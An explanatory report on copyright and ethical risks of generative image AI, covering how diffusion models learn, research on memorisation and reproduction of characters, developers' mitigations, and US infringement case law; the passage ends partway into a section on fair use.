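# Copyright and ethical risks of using generative AI in art and design

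## How do image generators learn from existing art, and what does copyright protect?

An image generator is an AI system that makes pictures from a written prompt, a reference image or both. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney became available to the public in 2022, and illustrators, advertising agencies, game studios and their clients now use such tools for work ranging from rough sketches to finished artwork. Developers train generators on very large collections of existing pictures, often without asking the people who made them. Artists, photo agencies and film studios have been suing over this since 2023. People who use generated images in paid work have more everyday worries: whether an image resembles somebody else's picture, whether anyone owns it, and whether using it is fair to other artists.

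Copyright is the main body of law involved. It is national law, and the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China differ on several of these points. How it applies depends a good deal on what a generator does with the pictures that go into it.

### From captioned images to a finished picture

The High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) contains a useful public description of how image generators learn from existing art. The photo agency Getty Images brought the London lawsuit against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion.

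LAION, a non-profit organisation in Hamburg, built the training dataset LAION-5B by picking out images from a public archive of web pages, together with their alt text, the hidden description that a web page attaches to a picture. The dataset has 5.85 billion captions, each paired with a link to an image rather than the image itself, so anyone who trains on it has to download the images first. Stability stored a copy of each image on rented Amazon servers, then made further temporary copies in the memory of the graphics chips used for training. A caption's copyright status can differ from its image's. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright along the generative-AI supply chain, gives the example of a copyrighted image with a public-domain caption.

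The learning itself is a long series of corrected guesses. Software compresses each image into a smaller numerical form and adds a random amount of noise, meaning random values that look like static on an old television. The network receives the noisy image and the caption, and estimates the noise. In the notation of *CopyrightMeter* (2024), a study of tools that protect artists' images, ε is the noise that the software really added, and ε_θ(x_t, y, t) is the network's estimate, given the noisy image x_t, the caption y and the noise step t. Training tries to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

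‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, y, t)‖²

θ stands for the network's weights, the many millions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start as random values. After each batch of images, the software adjusts them slightly in the direction that would have given a better estimate.

A single picture has little effect on the model's weights. Its correction is combined with those from the other images in the batch, and the weights move consistently only where many images push them in the same direction. Thousands of captioned photographs of lighthouses show a tall tower with a lamp at the top but differ in nearly everything else, so the weights mostly capture what the photographs have in common.

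To make a picture, the generator starts with pure noise. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers. At each step, the trained network uses those numbers to estimate the noise in the image, and software removes some of it, until a picture that fits the prompt is left. Repeating a prompt with the same starting noise gives practically the same picture, but new noise gives a different one. The generator does not look anything up in the training data during this process.

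Some generators use another method, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes. Developers convert images into tokens (small coded units) and train a network to predict one token after another, much as a chatbot predicts words. Captions serve the same purpose in both methods.

A finished image generator is too small to contain most of the pictures it was trained on. An expert witness in the Getty case put the downloaded LAION-5B dataset at around 220 terabytes and the weights of the first Stable Diffusion versions at 3.44 gigabytes. Stability told the U.S. Copyright Office that it had trained its model on about two billion image and caption pairs. That works out at less than two bytes of weights per picture, about the space needed to store two letters of the alphabet.

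That is an average, and the weights retain more of some pictures than others. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images that are distinct from its training examples, derived from one of them, or nearly identical to one. Engineers call the near-identical case memorisation. They attribute it mainly to duplicates in the training data and to pictures so unusual that the network cannot represent them together with others. For example, the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" produces an almost exact copy of one portrait photograph of her. The U.S. Copyright Office argues that in such cases the picture must exist in some form in the weights, since the prompt did not supply it. Memorisation affects a small share of training images, but users have no easy way to tell when it has happened.

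Developers can also build generators without scraping the web. Researchers at Cornell trained CommonCanvas on roughly 70 million images under Creative Commons licences, and reported performance comparable to Stable Diffusion 2 with less than 3% as much data. Getty sells a generator trained on its own licensed library.

### How an existing work gets into an output

An existing work can influence a generated image through the training data, fine-tuning, or a reference image that the user supplies. For a designer, these routes differ mainly in who copied the work and who knew about the copying.

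When an existing work influences an image through the training data, the developer chose that work and the user has probably never seen it. The user types a few words and cannot realistically tell which of several billion pictures shaped the result.

Fine-tuning means training a finished generator further on a small set of images. If the set is forty drawings by one illustrator, those drawings affect the generator's weights far more than any picture did in the original training. A technique called DreamBooth does this for a single subject. From some photographs of a pet, the generator learns to show that animal in new settings, and the technique would work as well on a cartoon character. Expert users can fine-tune generators at home because Stability and some other developers let the public download their weights. Whoever fine-tunes a generator has picked the images and usually knows whose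 they are, but someone who later downloads the fine-tuned version may not.

Using a reference image involves no training. The user uploads a picture, the software adds noise to it, and the network removes the noise, guided by the prompt, so generation starts from a noisy version of the upload instead of pure noise. Much of the original composition survives if the software adds only a little noise, but heavy noise leaves little more than the broad arrangement of light and dark. By uploading the file, the user has personally made a copy and can hardly deny having seen the original.

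A single image can draw on existing art in several ways. A studio might fine-tune a generator on a client's mascot and then upload a rough layout borrowed from a competitor's advertisement, while the background comes from what the model learned in its original training.

### What copyright protects

Copyright protects original expression, meaning the particular form an author gave a work. The bar for originality is low. In the United States, a work qualifies if the author made it independently and with a small spark of creativity, while EU courts ask whether it is the author's own intellectual creation. Ideas, subjects, facts and techniques are free for anyone to use. Anyone may paint a lighthouse in a storm, but copying a particular lighthouse painting, with its viewpoint, arrangement of waves and treatment of light, requires permission or a legal exception.

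The line between idea and expression is hard to draw, and image generators make it harder. The legal scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whom the U.S. Copyright Office quotes, note that the patterns in a network's weights can be highly abstract, highly specific or anywhere in between. For example, "lighthouses are tall" is an idea, but a pattern specific enough to reproduce one photograph is that photograph's expression. Cartoon characters are harder to classify because the law can protect the character as well as each drawing of it. A generator can therefore show Snoopy in a pose that nobody ever drew and still copy protected expression. The law professor Matthew Sag calls this the Snoopy problem.

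In the United States, *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works* gives the copyright owner of a picture the exclusive rights to reproduce it, prepare derivative works based on it, distribute copies and display it publicly. A derivative work is a new work that recasts, transforms or adapts an existing one, such as a sculpture made from a photograph or an animated version of a comic strip. American courts require substantial similarity for derivative works, as they do for copies, meaning that the new work must take enough protected expression from the old one. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Litchfield v. Spielberg* in 1984. An image generator's output does not become a derivative work of every picture in the training data just because those pictures helped to set the model's weights.

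Some copying is lawful without permission. In the United States the main defence is fair use, and the person who relies on it has to prove it. Courts weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

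Courts have no formula for weighing the fair use factors, and they judge a particular use of a picture, not the picture itself. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the photographer Lynn Goldsmith objected to a screenprint of the musician Prince that Warhol had based on her photograph. The Supreme Court considered the foundation's licensing of the print to a magazine, not Warhol's making of it decades earlier, and found that the licence served substantially the same purpose as her photograph. Justice Gorsuch added that showing the print in a non-profit museum might well be different. The U.S. Copyright Office likewise treats training, fine-tuning and deploying an AI generator as separate uses that each need their own analysis. Judges are still working out whether training is fair use.

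Statutes in the UK, the EU and China list specific exceptions rather than providing an open-ended defence of this kind. In 2019, the EU added an exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has opted out.

Moral rights protect an artist's personal connection to a work. The main ones are the right to be named as its author and the right to object to distorted versions, and the artist can keep them even after selling the copyright. In France they last indefinitely and the artist cannot sign them away. In the UK, under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an artist must assert the right to a credit and may waive it. US federal law grants moral rights only for a narrow class of works of visual art, such as paintings, sculptures and small signed editions, and excludes posters, advertising and work made for hire. So a designer who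 uses a colleague's illustration as a reference image in a generator may have a moral rights problem in Paris that would not arise in New York.

### Who is liable, and whether intent matters

A person who copies, adapts or publishes a protected work without permission or a defence is directly liable. US law does not require intent. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, an owner must prove only ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original elements of the work. In 1976 a federal court in New York held George Harrison liable for a melody he had copied subconsciously, and the same principle applies to pictures.

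Infringement does require copying, so two artists who arrive at similar drawings independently do not infringe each other's rights. It is less clear how that defence applies to a designer who never saw the original but used a generator trained on it. The infringer's state of mind does affect damages, because a finding of wilful infringement allows a higher award under section 504(c) of the US Copyright Act, according to a commentary on the legal news site Mondaq.

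Secondary liability is responsibility for an infringement that someone else committed. The US Copyright Act does not expressly address it, so the rules come from judges, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Vicarious liability falls on a party that profits from an infringement and could have stopped it. Contributory liability falls on a party that helps bring one about and, unlike vicarious liability, requires intent. The Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*, a music case, on 25 March 2026. An internet provider had received at least 163,148 infringement notices in two years and cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement. The Court held that knowledge of infringement was not enough for contributory liability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court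 Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a copyright owner can show intent only where the provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. The ruling matters more to the companies that run generators than to the designers who use them, because designers face direct liability for what they publish.

In the UK, secondary infringement means dealing in infringing copies, for instance by selling them or possessing them in the course of a business. It applies only to someone who knows or has reason to believe the copies infringe. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy, and Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025) reported in December 2025 that the question was going to the Court of Appeal.

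### Four kinds of risk

A generated image can cause trouble in four fairly distinct ways, and infringement is only one of them.

An image generator's output may infringe someone's copyright. For example, a toy company might ask for a friendly yellow creature to put on its packaging and get something very close to a film studio's character, without anyone at the company recognising it. The U.S. Copyright Office reports that users have already obtained near-exact film stills and copyrightable characters from generators.

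An AI-generated image may have no copyright owner. If a brewery pays for a label illustration that its designer made with a single prompt, and a rival brewery copies it, the first brewery probably has no copyright claim in the United States, because US law protects only expression that a person determined. The outcome could be different in the UK or China.

Using generated imagery may break a contract or a disclosure rule even if the image copies nobody's work. For example, an illustrator whose agreement with a publisher excludes generated imagery would breach it by generating the sky behind a hand-painted book cover.

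Finally, a use can be lawful and still wrong other artists. Suppose an agency asks an illustrator for a quote, finds it too high, and prompts a generator for pictures in her style instead. If none of the results closely resembles a particular drawing of hers, she may have no legal claim, but she has lost the job to a tool that may have learned from her portfolio. The artist Bonnie Smith wrote to the U.S. Copyright Office that unregulated use of AI tools "is actively threatening my ability to get jobs in my field".

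## How often do generators reproduce existing works?

Near-exact copies of training images seem rare, and newer generators appear to make fewer of them. Recognisable characters and logos are far more common. In March 2026 tests that deliberately tried to produce them, widely used generators made something recognisable in about a third of attempts. Nobody has a good estimate of how often generators reproduce existing works in ordinary use, when a designer asks for a kitchen or a fox with no existing work in mind.

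The figures vary partly because researchers measure different things. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) separates extraction, in which someone writes prompts intended to reproduce training data, from regurgitation, in which the data is reproduced unintentionally. Most published figures come from extraction or something close to it. They show what a generator can reproduce, but a designer who doesn't want to copy anyone mainly needs to know how often regurgitation happens.

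### Why some pictures come back

Duplicate images in the training data are the best-documented cause of memorisation. Training on many copies of one photograph repeatedly adjusts the model's weights towards reproducing it. Film posters, press portraits and product shots appear on many websites, so scraped datasets collect them repeatedly. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) found that a typical picture in one part of the LAION data appeared there about 12 times, while the pictures that Stable Diffusion reproduced most closely appeared about 34 times.

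Generators can also reproduce unusual images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tried to extract the 500 most unusual images in the training data of Imagen, a Google generator, and recovered three, each of which appeared only once in the data. The same approach with 10,000 unusual images recovered none from Stable Diffusion. They attributed the difference to Imagen's larger network, longer training and smaller dataset.

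Captions also affect copying, because nothing in the training separates a phrase from a picture it nearly always accompanies. When Somepalli and colleagues put the words "Canvas Wall Art Print" in a prompt, about a fifth of the results contained one particular sofa from the training data, presumably because sellers had shown many prints hanging above it. In *You Don't Need All That Attention*, Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026) studied attention in such cases, meaning the weight the network gives each part of the prompt as it removes noise. With a memorised caption, a few positions in the prompt receive far more attention than usual.

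Zhao and colleagues also distinguish verbatim memorisation, where the output is nearly identical to a training image, from template memorisation, where the output closely follows a training image but some parts differ, as in the image of the sofa with a new print above it.

An online print-on-demand shop photographs one T-shirt on one model and uses the photograph as a template, onto which its software pastes thousands of designs. The pictures differ only in the design, and their captions share a phrase such as "unisex T-shirt". *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2025) found that the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" made one generator produce the face of a real person.

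Generators reproduce famous characters for a somewhat different reason. Spider-Man appears in a huge number of distinct pictures, in many poses and by many artists. Because they all show the same character, a generator can draw him without having memorised any single picture. The same is true of logos on shoes, laptops and shopfronts.

Small training sets make copying much more likely, which is the main worry with fine-tuning. Somepalli and colleagues compared generators trained on 300, 3,000 and 30,000 photographs of faces. Most outputs of the generator trained on 300 photographs were extremely close to one of them. The generator trained on 3,000 copied only occasionally, and the one trained on 30,000 produced faces that resembled the training photographs but did not match them.

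Unlike those generators, which were trained from scratch, a fine-tuned generator starts from a finished model. *Revealing Subtle Phenotypes in Small Microscopy Datasets Using Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) compares four fine-tuning methods on microscope images. All four tended to memorise the training images when there were only ten. With 50, a popular method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, began to produce new images, while full fine-tuning still struggled to do so. The thresholds may differ for art, but a set of forty drawings by one illustrator is in the same range. Larger LoRA add-ons memorise more, according to *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026).

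Memorised material can appear in images of other subjects. Yarkoni and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on photographs of a coffee mug with various patterns pasted onto it. When they asked for a tea cup, the backgrounds resembled the mug photographs in colour and texture. A studio that fine-tunes a model on one client's product photographs could find traces of them in images it makes for someone else.

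### The first counts

Somepalli and colleagues made the first well-known measurement of copying by Stable Diffusion, using version 1.4. They generated a picture from each of 9,000 captions chosen at random from a set of 12 million of the model's training images. Software then compared each output with all 12 million images using SSCD, a similarity score that other researchers had designed for detecting copies. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5, and the researchers saw a significant amount of copying among these. The copying was often partial, with a background from a training image behind a new subject. No output matched the picture whose caption was its prompt.

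The 1.88% figure is too low as a measure of all copying, because the search covered less than 0.6% of the training data and missed any copies of the rest. For ordinary design work it is probably too high. The prompts were captions from the training data, which contain the phrases most likely to make a generator reproduce a memorised picture, and few designers write prompts like that.

To test the worst case, Nasr and colleagues had Stable Diffusion generate 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images in its training data, 175 million pictures in total. Different starting noise normally produces a different picture, so they flagged a caption if at least ten of its 500 pictures were nearly identical. They compared the flagged pictures with the training images and found 94 copies by a strict measure of pixel distance. Inspection by eye brought the total to 109.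 More than half were photographs of a recognisable person, and most of the others showed products, logos or posters. About a third of the originals carried an explicit copyright notice that did not permit reuse.

They ran the same test on Imagen with only the 1,000 most duplicated captions, and 23 of them gave copies.

Stable Diffusion produced 109 copies from 350,000 captions, or about one per 3,200, even though the captions were chosen because they were likely to produce copies. This rate is far below the one Somepalli and colleagues found, mainly because the criterion was stricter. An image had to match a training image almost pixel for pixel, so reproducing only a background object, such as a sofa, would not have counted.

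A search for copies of specific images would miss a new drawing of Batman. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested whether generated characters were recognisable, whatever their pose. The study used 50 popular characters from films, cartoons and video games, mostly with the generator Playground v2.5. The AI model GPT-4V judged the images and was right about 82.5% of the time. Prompts that named the character produced about 30 of the 50, and descriptions of about 60 words that left out the name still produced 24.

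Two ordinary words were sometimes enough to reproduce an existing character. "Videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. This is the finding most relevant to design work, because someone could easily write those words in a brief for a plumbing firm's mobile game without wanting Mario.

Human judges gave even higher figures in *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI* (2024). Five people examined images from seven generators, including Midjourney and DALL·E 3, and judged nearly all of the images to be infringing when the prompt named the character. However, the researchers had written those prompts to elicit infringing images, and the judges were assessing resemblance, which is not the same as a court finding infringement.

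### Tests on newer generators

The broadest recent test comes from Sony, which owns many film and game characters. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) ran 1,809 prompts through fourteen generators in March 2026, with two images per prompt unless the generator refused. The prompts targeted 201 cartoon, comic and video game characters, company logos and celebrities. An AI model judged whether each image contained anything recognisable. The percentages below are shares of all attempts, including refusals.

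| Generator | Refused | Recognisable character, logo or celebrity |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 5% | 49% |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 11% | 45% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 6% | 44% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (run locally) | 0% | 44% |
| Stable Image Core (Stability AI) | 1% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (Stability AI) | 1% | 41% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 16% | 40% |
| Stable Image Ultra (Stability AI) | 1% | 38% |
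| PixArt-Sigma (run locally) | 0% | 35% |
| FLUX.1-dev (run locally) | 0% | 34% |
| Gen-4 Image (Runway) | 31% | 19% |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 11% | 18% |
| Titan Image G2 (Amazon) | 50% | 17% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 37% | 14% |

The average success rate was 34%. Prompts that named the target succeeded about half the time, compared with 27 to 28% for prompts that only described it. Descriptions of superheroes and villains worked best, at nearly 50%, while those of celebrities worked in only 7 to 8% of attempts.

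These rates don't apply to everyday work, because even the prompts without names described their targets closely. The one for Apple's logo, for example, mentioned a stylised fruit with a bite taken out of its left side. Logos and celebrities also raise trade mark and likeness questions more than copyright ones. The AI judge was right only about 68% of the time on a separate set of test images, and it tended to report famous characters and brands that weren't there. The table is more reliable as a rough ranking than as a set of exact percentages, and companies may have changed their filters since March.

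Hoag and colleagues also found that well-known targets appeared 1.7 times as often as less well-known ones, though they warn that the AI judge probably recognises famous ones more easily. Likewise, a designer will spot Wonder Woman immediately, but probably not a character from a small publisher's picture book.

Yarkoni and colleagues tested prompts closer to ordinary use. They combined 108 product phrases from online shops' websites, such as "shower curtain" and "phone case", with simple descriptions like "floral" or "abstract art". Stable Diffusion 1.4 made 11,400 images from these prompts. For 43 of the 108 phrases, the images reproduced at least one template from a shop's photographs, for a total of 67 templates. The team identified the templates mostly by eye, then showed a sample to 70 volunteers, whose judgements agreed with the team's.

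The researchers searched two large collections of prompts to see whether real users run into this. Their phrases occurred in 12,706 of 7.13 million Midjourney prompts and 818 of 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts, fewer than one in 500 in both cases. They then ran 35 short prompts that contained a phrase, and 15 reproduced a template. So the problem seems uncommon across all prompts but quite serious for anyone who makes product mock-ups. The sample was small and hand-picked, and the researchers say the true frequency is unknown.

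Newer generators still reproduce existing works, but less than older ones did. Yarkoni and colleagues found templates in Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX Schnell and Midjourney v6.1, though to a lesser extent than in older versions. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) reports a test of Stable Diffusion 3 with 500 prompts known to trigger memorised images in earlier versions. Only 32 still gave an image with a similarity score above 0.30. Because the prompts were assembled for older generators, the test could not reveal anything that Stable Diffusion 3 had newly memorised.

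A more reassuring result comes from *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), which compared generated pictures with the most similar human-made ones in the training set. It flagged an output only if the resemblance was closer than 99% of the resemblances between independent human artworks in the same style. On a measure of overall content, it flagged no outputs from either of the two generators tested. This suggests that typical outputs are no closer to existing art than human artists' works are to each other. But a measure of overall content can miss a copied detail, which is why Somepalli and colleagues used a different method for one of their comparisons.

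### What developers do about it

The simplest way to reduce copying is to remove duplicates before training. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from a standard collection of 50,000 tiny photographs, the number of training images reproduced fell from 1,280 to 986. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, reports a larger effect in small test models, which produced a fifth as many potentially memorised images after near-duplicates were removed. Removing duplicates probably explains some of the improvement in newer generators. It helps less with shop templates, because many variants of the same product photograph are not detected as duplicates, and little with characters, who appear in thousands of different pictures.

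Training only on licensed images may not stop a generator from reproducing copyrighted characters. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) point out in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* that generative models have reproduced copyrighted content they were never explicitly trained on. One possible reason is that people release photographs of costumes, toys and murals under free licences that do not cover the characters shown.

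Removing a work from a finished generator, which engineers call machine unlearning, is harder. Zhao and colleagues note that it takes a new round of fine-tuning for each set of images to be removed, and that supposedly removed material often reappears. Alkhatib and colleagues argue that developers should instead aim for a statistical limit on how often unwanted outputs appear, since even a generator that was never trained on a given work may produce something like it.

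Most commercial services add filters that may refuse a prompt, rewrite it or check the finished picture. Hoag and colleagues could not tell which of these had caused a refusal, because the services return only a general content moderation error. Gen-4 Image, Nova Canvas and Titan Image G2 refused about 80% of prompts that named a target, but only 1 to 2% of prompts for logos. Together, the fourteen generators refused only 7 to 8% of prompts that described a target without naming it. The filters therefore offer little protection against accidental copying, since a designer who reproduces a character by accident has not typed its name.

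The generators that people run on their own computers did not block any requests. A studio that runs FLUX.1-dev or Stable Diffusion this way has no filter unless it adds one.

Rewriting a prompt can work better than refusing it. He and colleagues imitated the approach used for DALL·E, in which a language model turns the user's words into a longer, more generic description. The number of recognisable characters fell from about 30 to about 14 out of 50. They then added a negative prompt, which tells the generator what to avoid, including the character's name and typical features. This reduced the number to about four, and the pictures still fitted the general request. However, the service has to work out which character a prompt is likely to produce. He and colleagues assumed that it could, and outlined two possible methods.

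A filter that checks finished pictures has to recognise protected works. The AI judge in the Sony test was the best of 14 publicly available models, but it misjudged nearly a third of the test images. Commercial filters may be more accurate, but developers rarely publish details. These filters can't be expected to recognise an illustrator's work if they have not been exposed to it, so they protect famous studios better than freelance artists.

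Researchers are also trying to disrupt memorisation while the model is generating a picture. Some of these methods vary the wording of the prompt, which can reduce copying but weakens the match between prompt and picture, according to *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026). Yarkoni and colleagues tried one existing method on the 43 product phrases that had produced templates. In a fresh run, 28 of the phrases produced templates again without the method, compared with 22 with it. Some of the altered prompts no longer produced the requested item.

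### The chance over a whole project

A low rate per image can add up. Suppose that one output in 2,000 closely resembles a protected work. The chance that a single image is free of the problem is 0.9995. If the images are independent of each other, a designer who generates 200 has this chance of getting at least one close resemblance:

1 − 0.9995^200 ≈ 0.095

If each image had a one in 2,000 chance of reproducing an existing work, the chance of at least one reproduction in 200 images would be about 9.5%. That rate is only an illustration. At one in 200 the chance would be about 63%, and at one in 20,000 about 1%. Rates for ordinary briefs are poorly known, and they surely differ between a watercolour of a harbour and a masked hero on a rooftop.

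The assumption of independence also fails when a designer repeats a prompt. Suppose one prompt in 400 triggers a memorised picture a fifth of the time and all others are harmless. The average is still one output in 2,000, and a designer who tries 200 unrelated prompts once each still has about a 9.5% chance of getting at least one copy. Running a single prompt 200 times lowers that chance to about 0.25%, but if the prompt does trigger a memorised picture, roughly 40 of the 200 outputs will contain the copied material.

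Repetition is a useful warning that an image may be a copy. Nasr and colleagues found copies by looking for pictures that recurred from different starting noise, and a designer who sees the same armchair in every fifth image has good reason to search for its source. Repetition won't reveal a copy that appears only once among 200 different prompts.

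## When does an AI-made image infringe copyright?

An AI-made image infringes copyright if it takes enough protected expression from an existing work and no exception covers the copying. Courts have no separate test for generators. The law is unsettled on whether a user infringes by generating a copy of a picture they have never seen.

The film studios' lawsuit against Midjourney and the Chinese rulings on the television hero Ultraman concern the companies that run generators. Guidance for users comes mostly from older disputes about photographs, comics and furniture, and from a pending American case about a tattoo.

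### The American test

In the United States, a copyright owner who sues for infringement must prove ownership and copying. To prove copying, the owner must show that the defendant actually copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to its protected expression.

Ownership is usually easy to prove. Owners of American works must register them before suing, which studios do routinely but many illustrators do not. A photographer who finds her picture in somebody's generated poster can still register it and sue. However, if the infringement began before she registered, she generally cannot recover her legal fees or statutory damages (an amount within a range set by law, awarded without proof of loss).

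Copyright owners rarely have direct evidence of copying, so they normally show that the defendant had access to the work, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see it, and that the two works share details unlikely to be a coincidence. If the works are strikingly similar, a court may infer copying without separate proof of access.

Proving access has been an obstacle for small artists. In 2009, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected a claim by the T-shirt company Art Attacks Ink that the Bratz dolls copied its cartoon girls. The company had sold its shirts at fairs and shown the designs on a slow website, and the court did not think this gave the dolls' makers a reasonable chance of seeing them. A picture on such a website could now be in a training dataset even if hardly anyone had visited the page. The copyright owner could then argue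 that a designer had access to the picture by using a generator trained on that dataset. Owners can search LAION's dataset because it published its list of image links, but many developers do not disclose their training data, and an owner may need a court order to see it.

An owner who proves that a picture was in the training data still needs to show similarities of detail, because one picture among billions normally has little influence on the weights. Strong proof of access also cannot make up for weak similarity. The Ninth Circuit abolished a rule allowing this in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), a music case.

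The defence of independent creation is unlikely to help a designer who never saw the original, because a memorised photograph that comes out of a generator is a copy, whoever typed the prompt. In *De Acosta v. Brown* (1944), a federal appeals court held the publisher Hearst liable for printing a story that its author had taken from someone else's screenplay, although Hearst didn't know this. A brewery that unknowingly prints a generated label containing a copied image is in much the same position.

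Once the owner has shown copying, the court compares the works, ignoring any elements that copyright doesn't protect. In *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018), Jacobus Rentmeester had photographed the basketball player Michael Jordan leaping towards a hoop with his legs spread like a ballet dancer's. Nike then commissioned its own photograph of Jordan in a similar leap, against the Chicago skyline. The Ninth Circuit held that Rentmeester's copyright didn't cover the pose itself, only his particular combination of choices about pose, timing, angle, setting and light. Nike's photograph differed in enough of these choices that the court dismissed the case before trial.

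The same court gives narrower protection where the subject leaves an artist few choices. In *Satava v. Lowry* (2003), a maker of glass-in-glass jellyfish sculptures could prevent only virtually identical copies, because any realistic jellyfish in clear glass will look much like his. Likewise, a generated picture of a red apple on a white background can closely resemble a stock photograph without infringing it.

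### The tattoo case

In the Ninth Circuit, a copyright owner must satisfy two tests to prove substantial similarity. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) explains that courts first apply an extrinsic test, which objectively compares the protected elements, often with the help of experts. If the works pass, a jury applies the intrinsic test and decides whether an ordinary reasonable observer would find them substantially similar in "total concept and feel".

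The phrase comes from a 1970 dispute over greeting cards. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace ‘Similarity’ Test*, the appeals court agreed that most elements of the cards, such as common phrases, could not be protected individually, but found the cards substantially similar when it considered those elements together. The two-part test followed in 1977, in a case about McDonald's advertisements that resembled a children's television programme. The law firm MSK notes that the intrinsic part began as a factual comparison of expression and only later came to depend on the jury's subjective impression.

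*Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* has put the intrinsic test in doubt. In 1989 the photographer Jeffrey Sedlik made a well-known portrait of Miles Davis, which the tattoo artist Kat Von D (Katherine Von Drachenberg) later inked on a friend's arm without a licence. Haug Partners' *Intrinsic Test Called into Question as Ninth Circuit Affirms Jury Verdict* describes her as tracing the photograph meticulously, and nobody disputed that she had copied it. In January 2024 a jury found no infringement because it thought the tattoo and the photograph did not share a similar total concept and feel.

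Three appeal judges upheld the verdict on 2 January 2026, but two of them thought the law they were applying was wrong. Judge Kim Wardlaw wrote that "this test and outcome distort copyright law", as Legal Newsline reported, and Judge Anthony Johnstone wrote that "a test that produces such a result cannot be right". One of their complaints, the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains, is that defendants can often get an appeal court to review the extrinsic comparison, whereas an owner who loses on the jury's impression effectively has no appeal.

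Asking ordinary viewers to judge similarity has some merit, because copyright is meant to protect what an audience values in a work, and experts who analyze a picture element by element may miss it. Even Judge Wardlaw accepted that a similar concept and feel may be important evidence of infringement. A group of copyright scholars filed a brief supporting the tattoo artist.

On 9 June 2026, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case en banc, before a larger panel that can overturn the court's earlier decisions. The order also vacated the January ruling, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Grants Rare Rehearing In Kat Von D Tattoo Fight*. Law360 reported that Sedlik's lawyers asked the larger panel at the hearing to end the intrinsic test. The IP Policy Institute's *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026) announced a discussion of the hearing for 7 October, a few days after it took place. No decision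 appeared to have followed by early December.

For now, the two-part test applies in the western states, where many film studios and AI companies are based. If the court drops the intrinsic part, a designer whose generated picture closely follows a photograph could no longer rely on a jury finding the mood different. The ruling won't bind courts elsewhere. In New York, for example, judges commonly consider whether an ordinary observer would overlook the differences between two works and see their aesthetic appeal as the same.

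### Characters

Snoopy has protection apart from any single drawing of him, but American courts do not extend this to every character. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a man who built and sold replicas of the Batmobile argued that the car was not a character at all. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and set three conditions:

1. the character has physical as well as conceptual qualities;
2. it is defined clearly enough to be recognisable as the same character wherever it appears;
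3. it is especially distinctive and contains some unique elements of expression.

The Batmobile qualified although its design had changed over the years, because it remained a bat-like, high-tech crime-fighting car. In *Daniels v. Walt Disney* (2020), the same court ruled that the Moodsters, five colour-coded cartoon creatures that each stood for an emotion, did not qualify because their appearance had changed too much between versions and little about them was distinctive. Their creator's copyright claim over the Disney film *Inside Out* therefore failed.

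Two rulings by the federal appeals court in New York show when one superhero infringes the copyright in another. In *Detective Comics v. Bruns* (1940), the publisher of Superman won against a rival hero called Wonderman, who hid a skintight costume under ordinary clothes, stopped bullets and was the strongest man in the world. The judges thought it unimportant that Superman's costume was blue and Wonderman's was red. They agreed that nobody could own the general idea of a benevolent Hercules, but the rival publisher had also taken specific details. In *Warner Bros. v. ABC* (1983), the owners of Superman lost against a television comedy about a timid teacher with a magic suit who flies badly and crashes into things, because he was clearly a different character despite having some of Superman's powers.

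Copyright in a character covers new poses and settings, so a character is much easier to infringe than a photograph. Changing the colours or removing the emblem may not avoid infringement if the figure remains recognisable.

Copyright in a character also expires one version at a time. The Mickey Mouse of the 1928 film *Steamboat Willie* has been free to use in the United States since 2024, but features that Disney added in later films remain protected until the copyright in those films expires. A generator trained on every version of Mickey may well mix them.

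### When the user claims fair use

A user whose image is substantially similar to a protected work can still rely on fair use. Before 2023, many American defendants argued that their version was transformative because it gave the original a new meaning or message. Some courts readily accepted this argument, especially for art.

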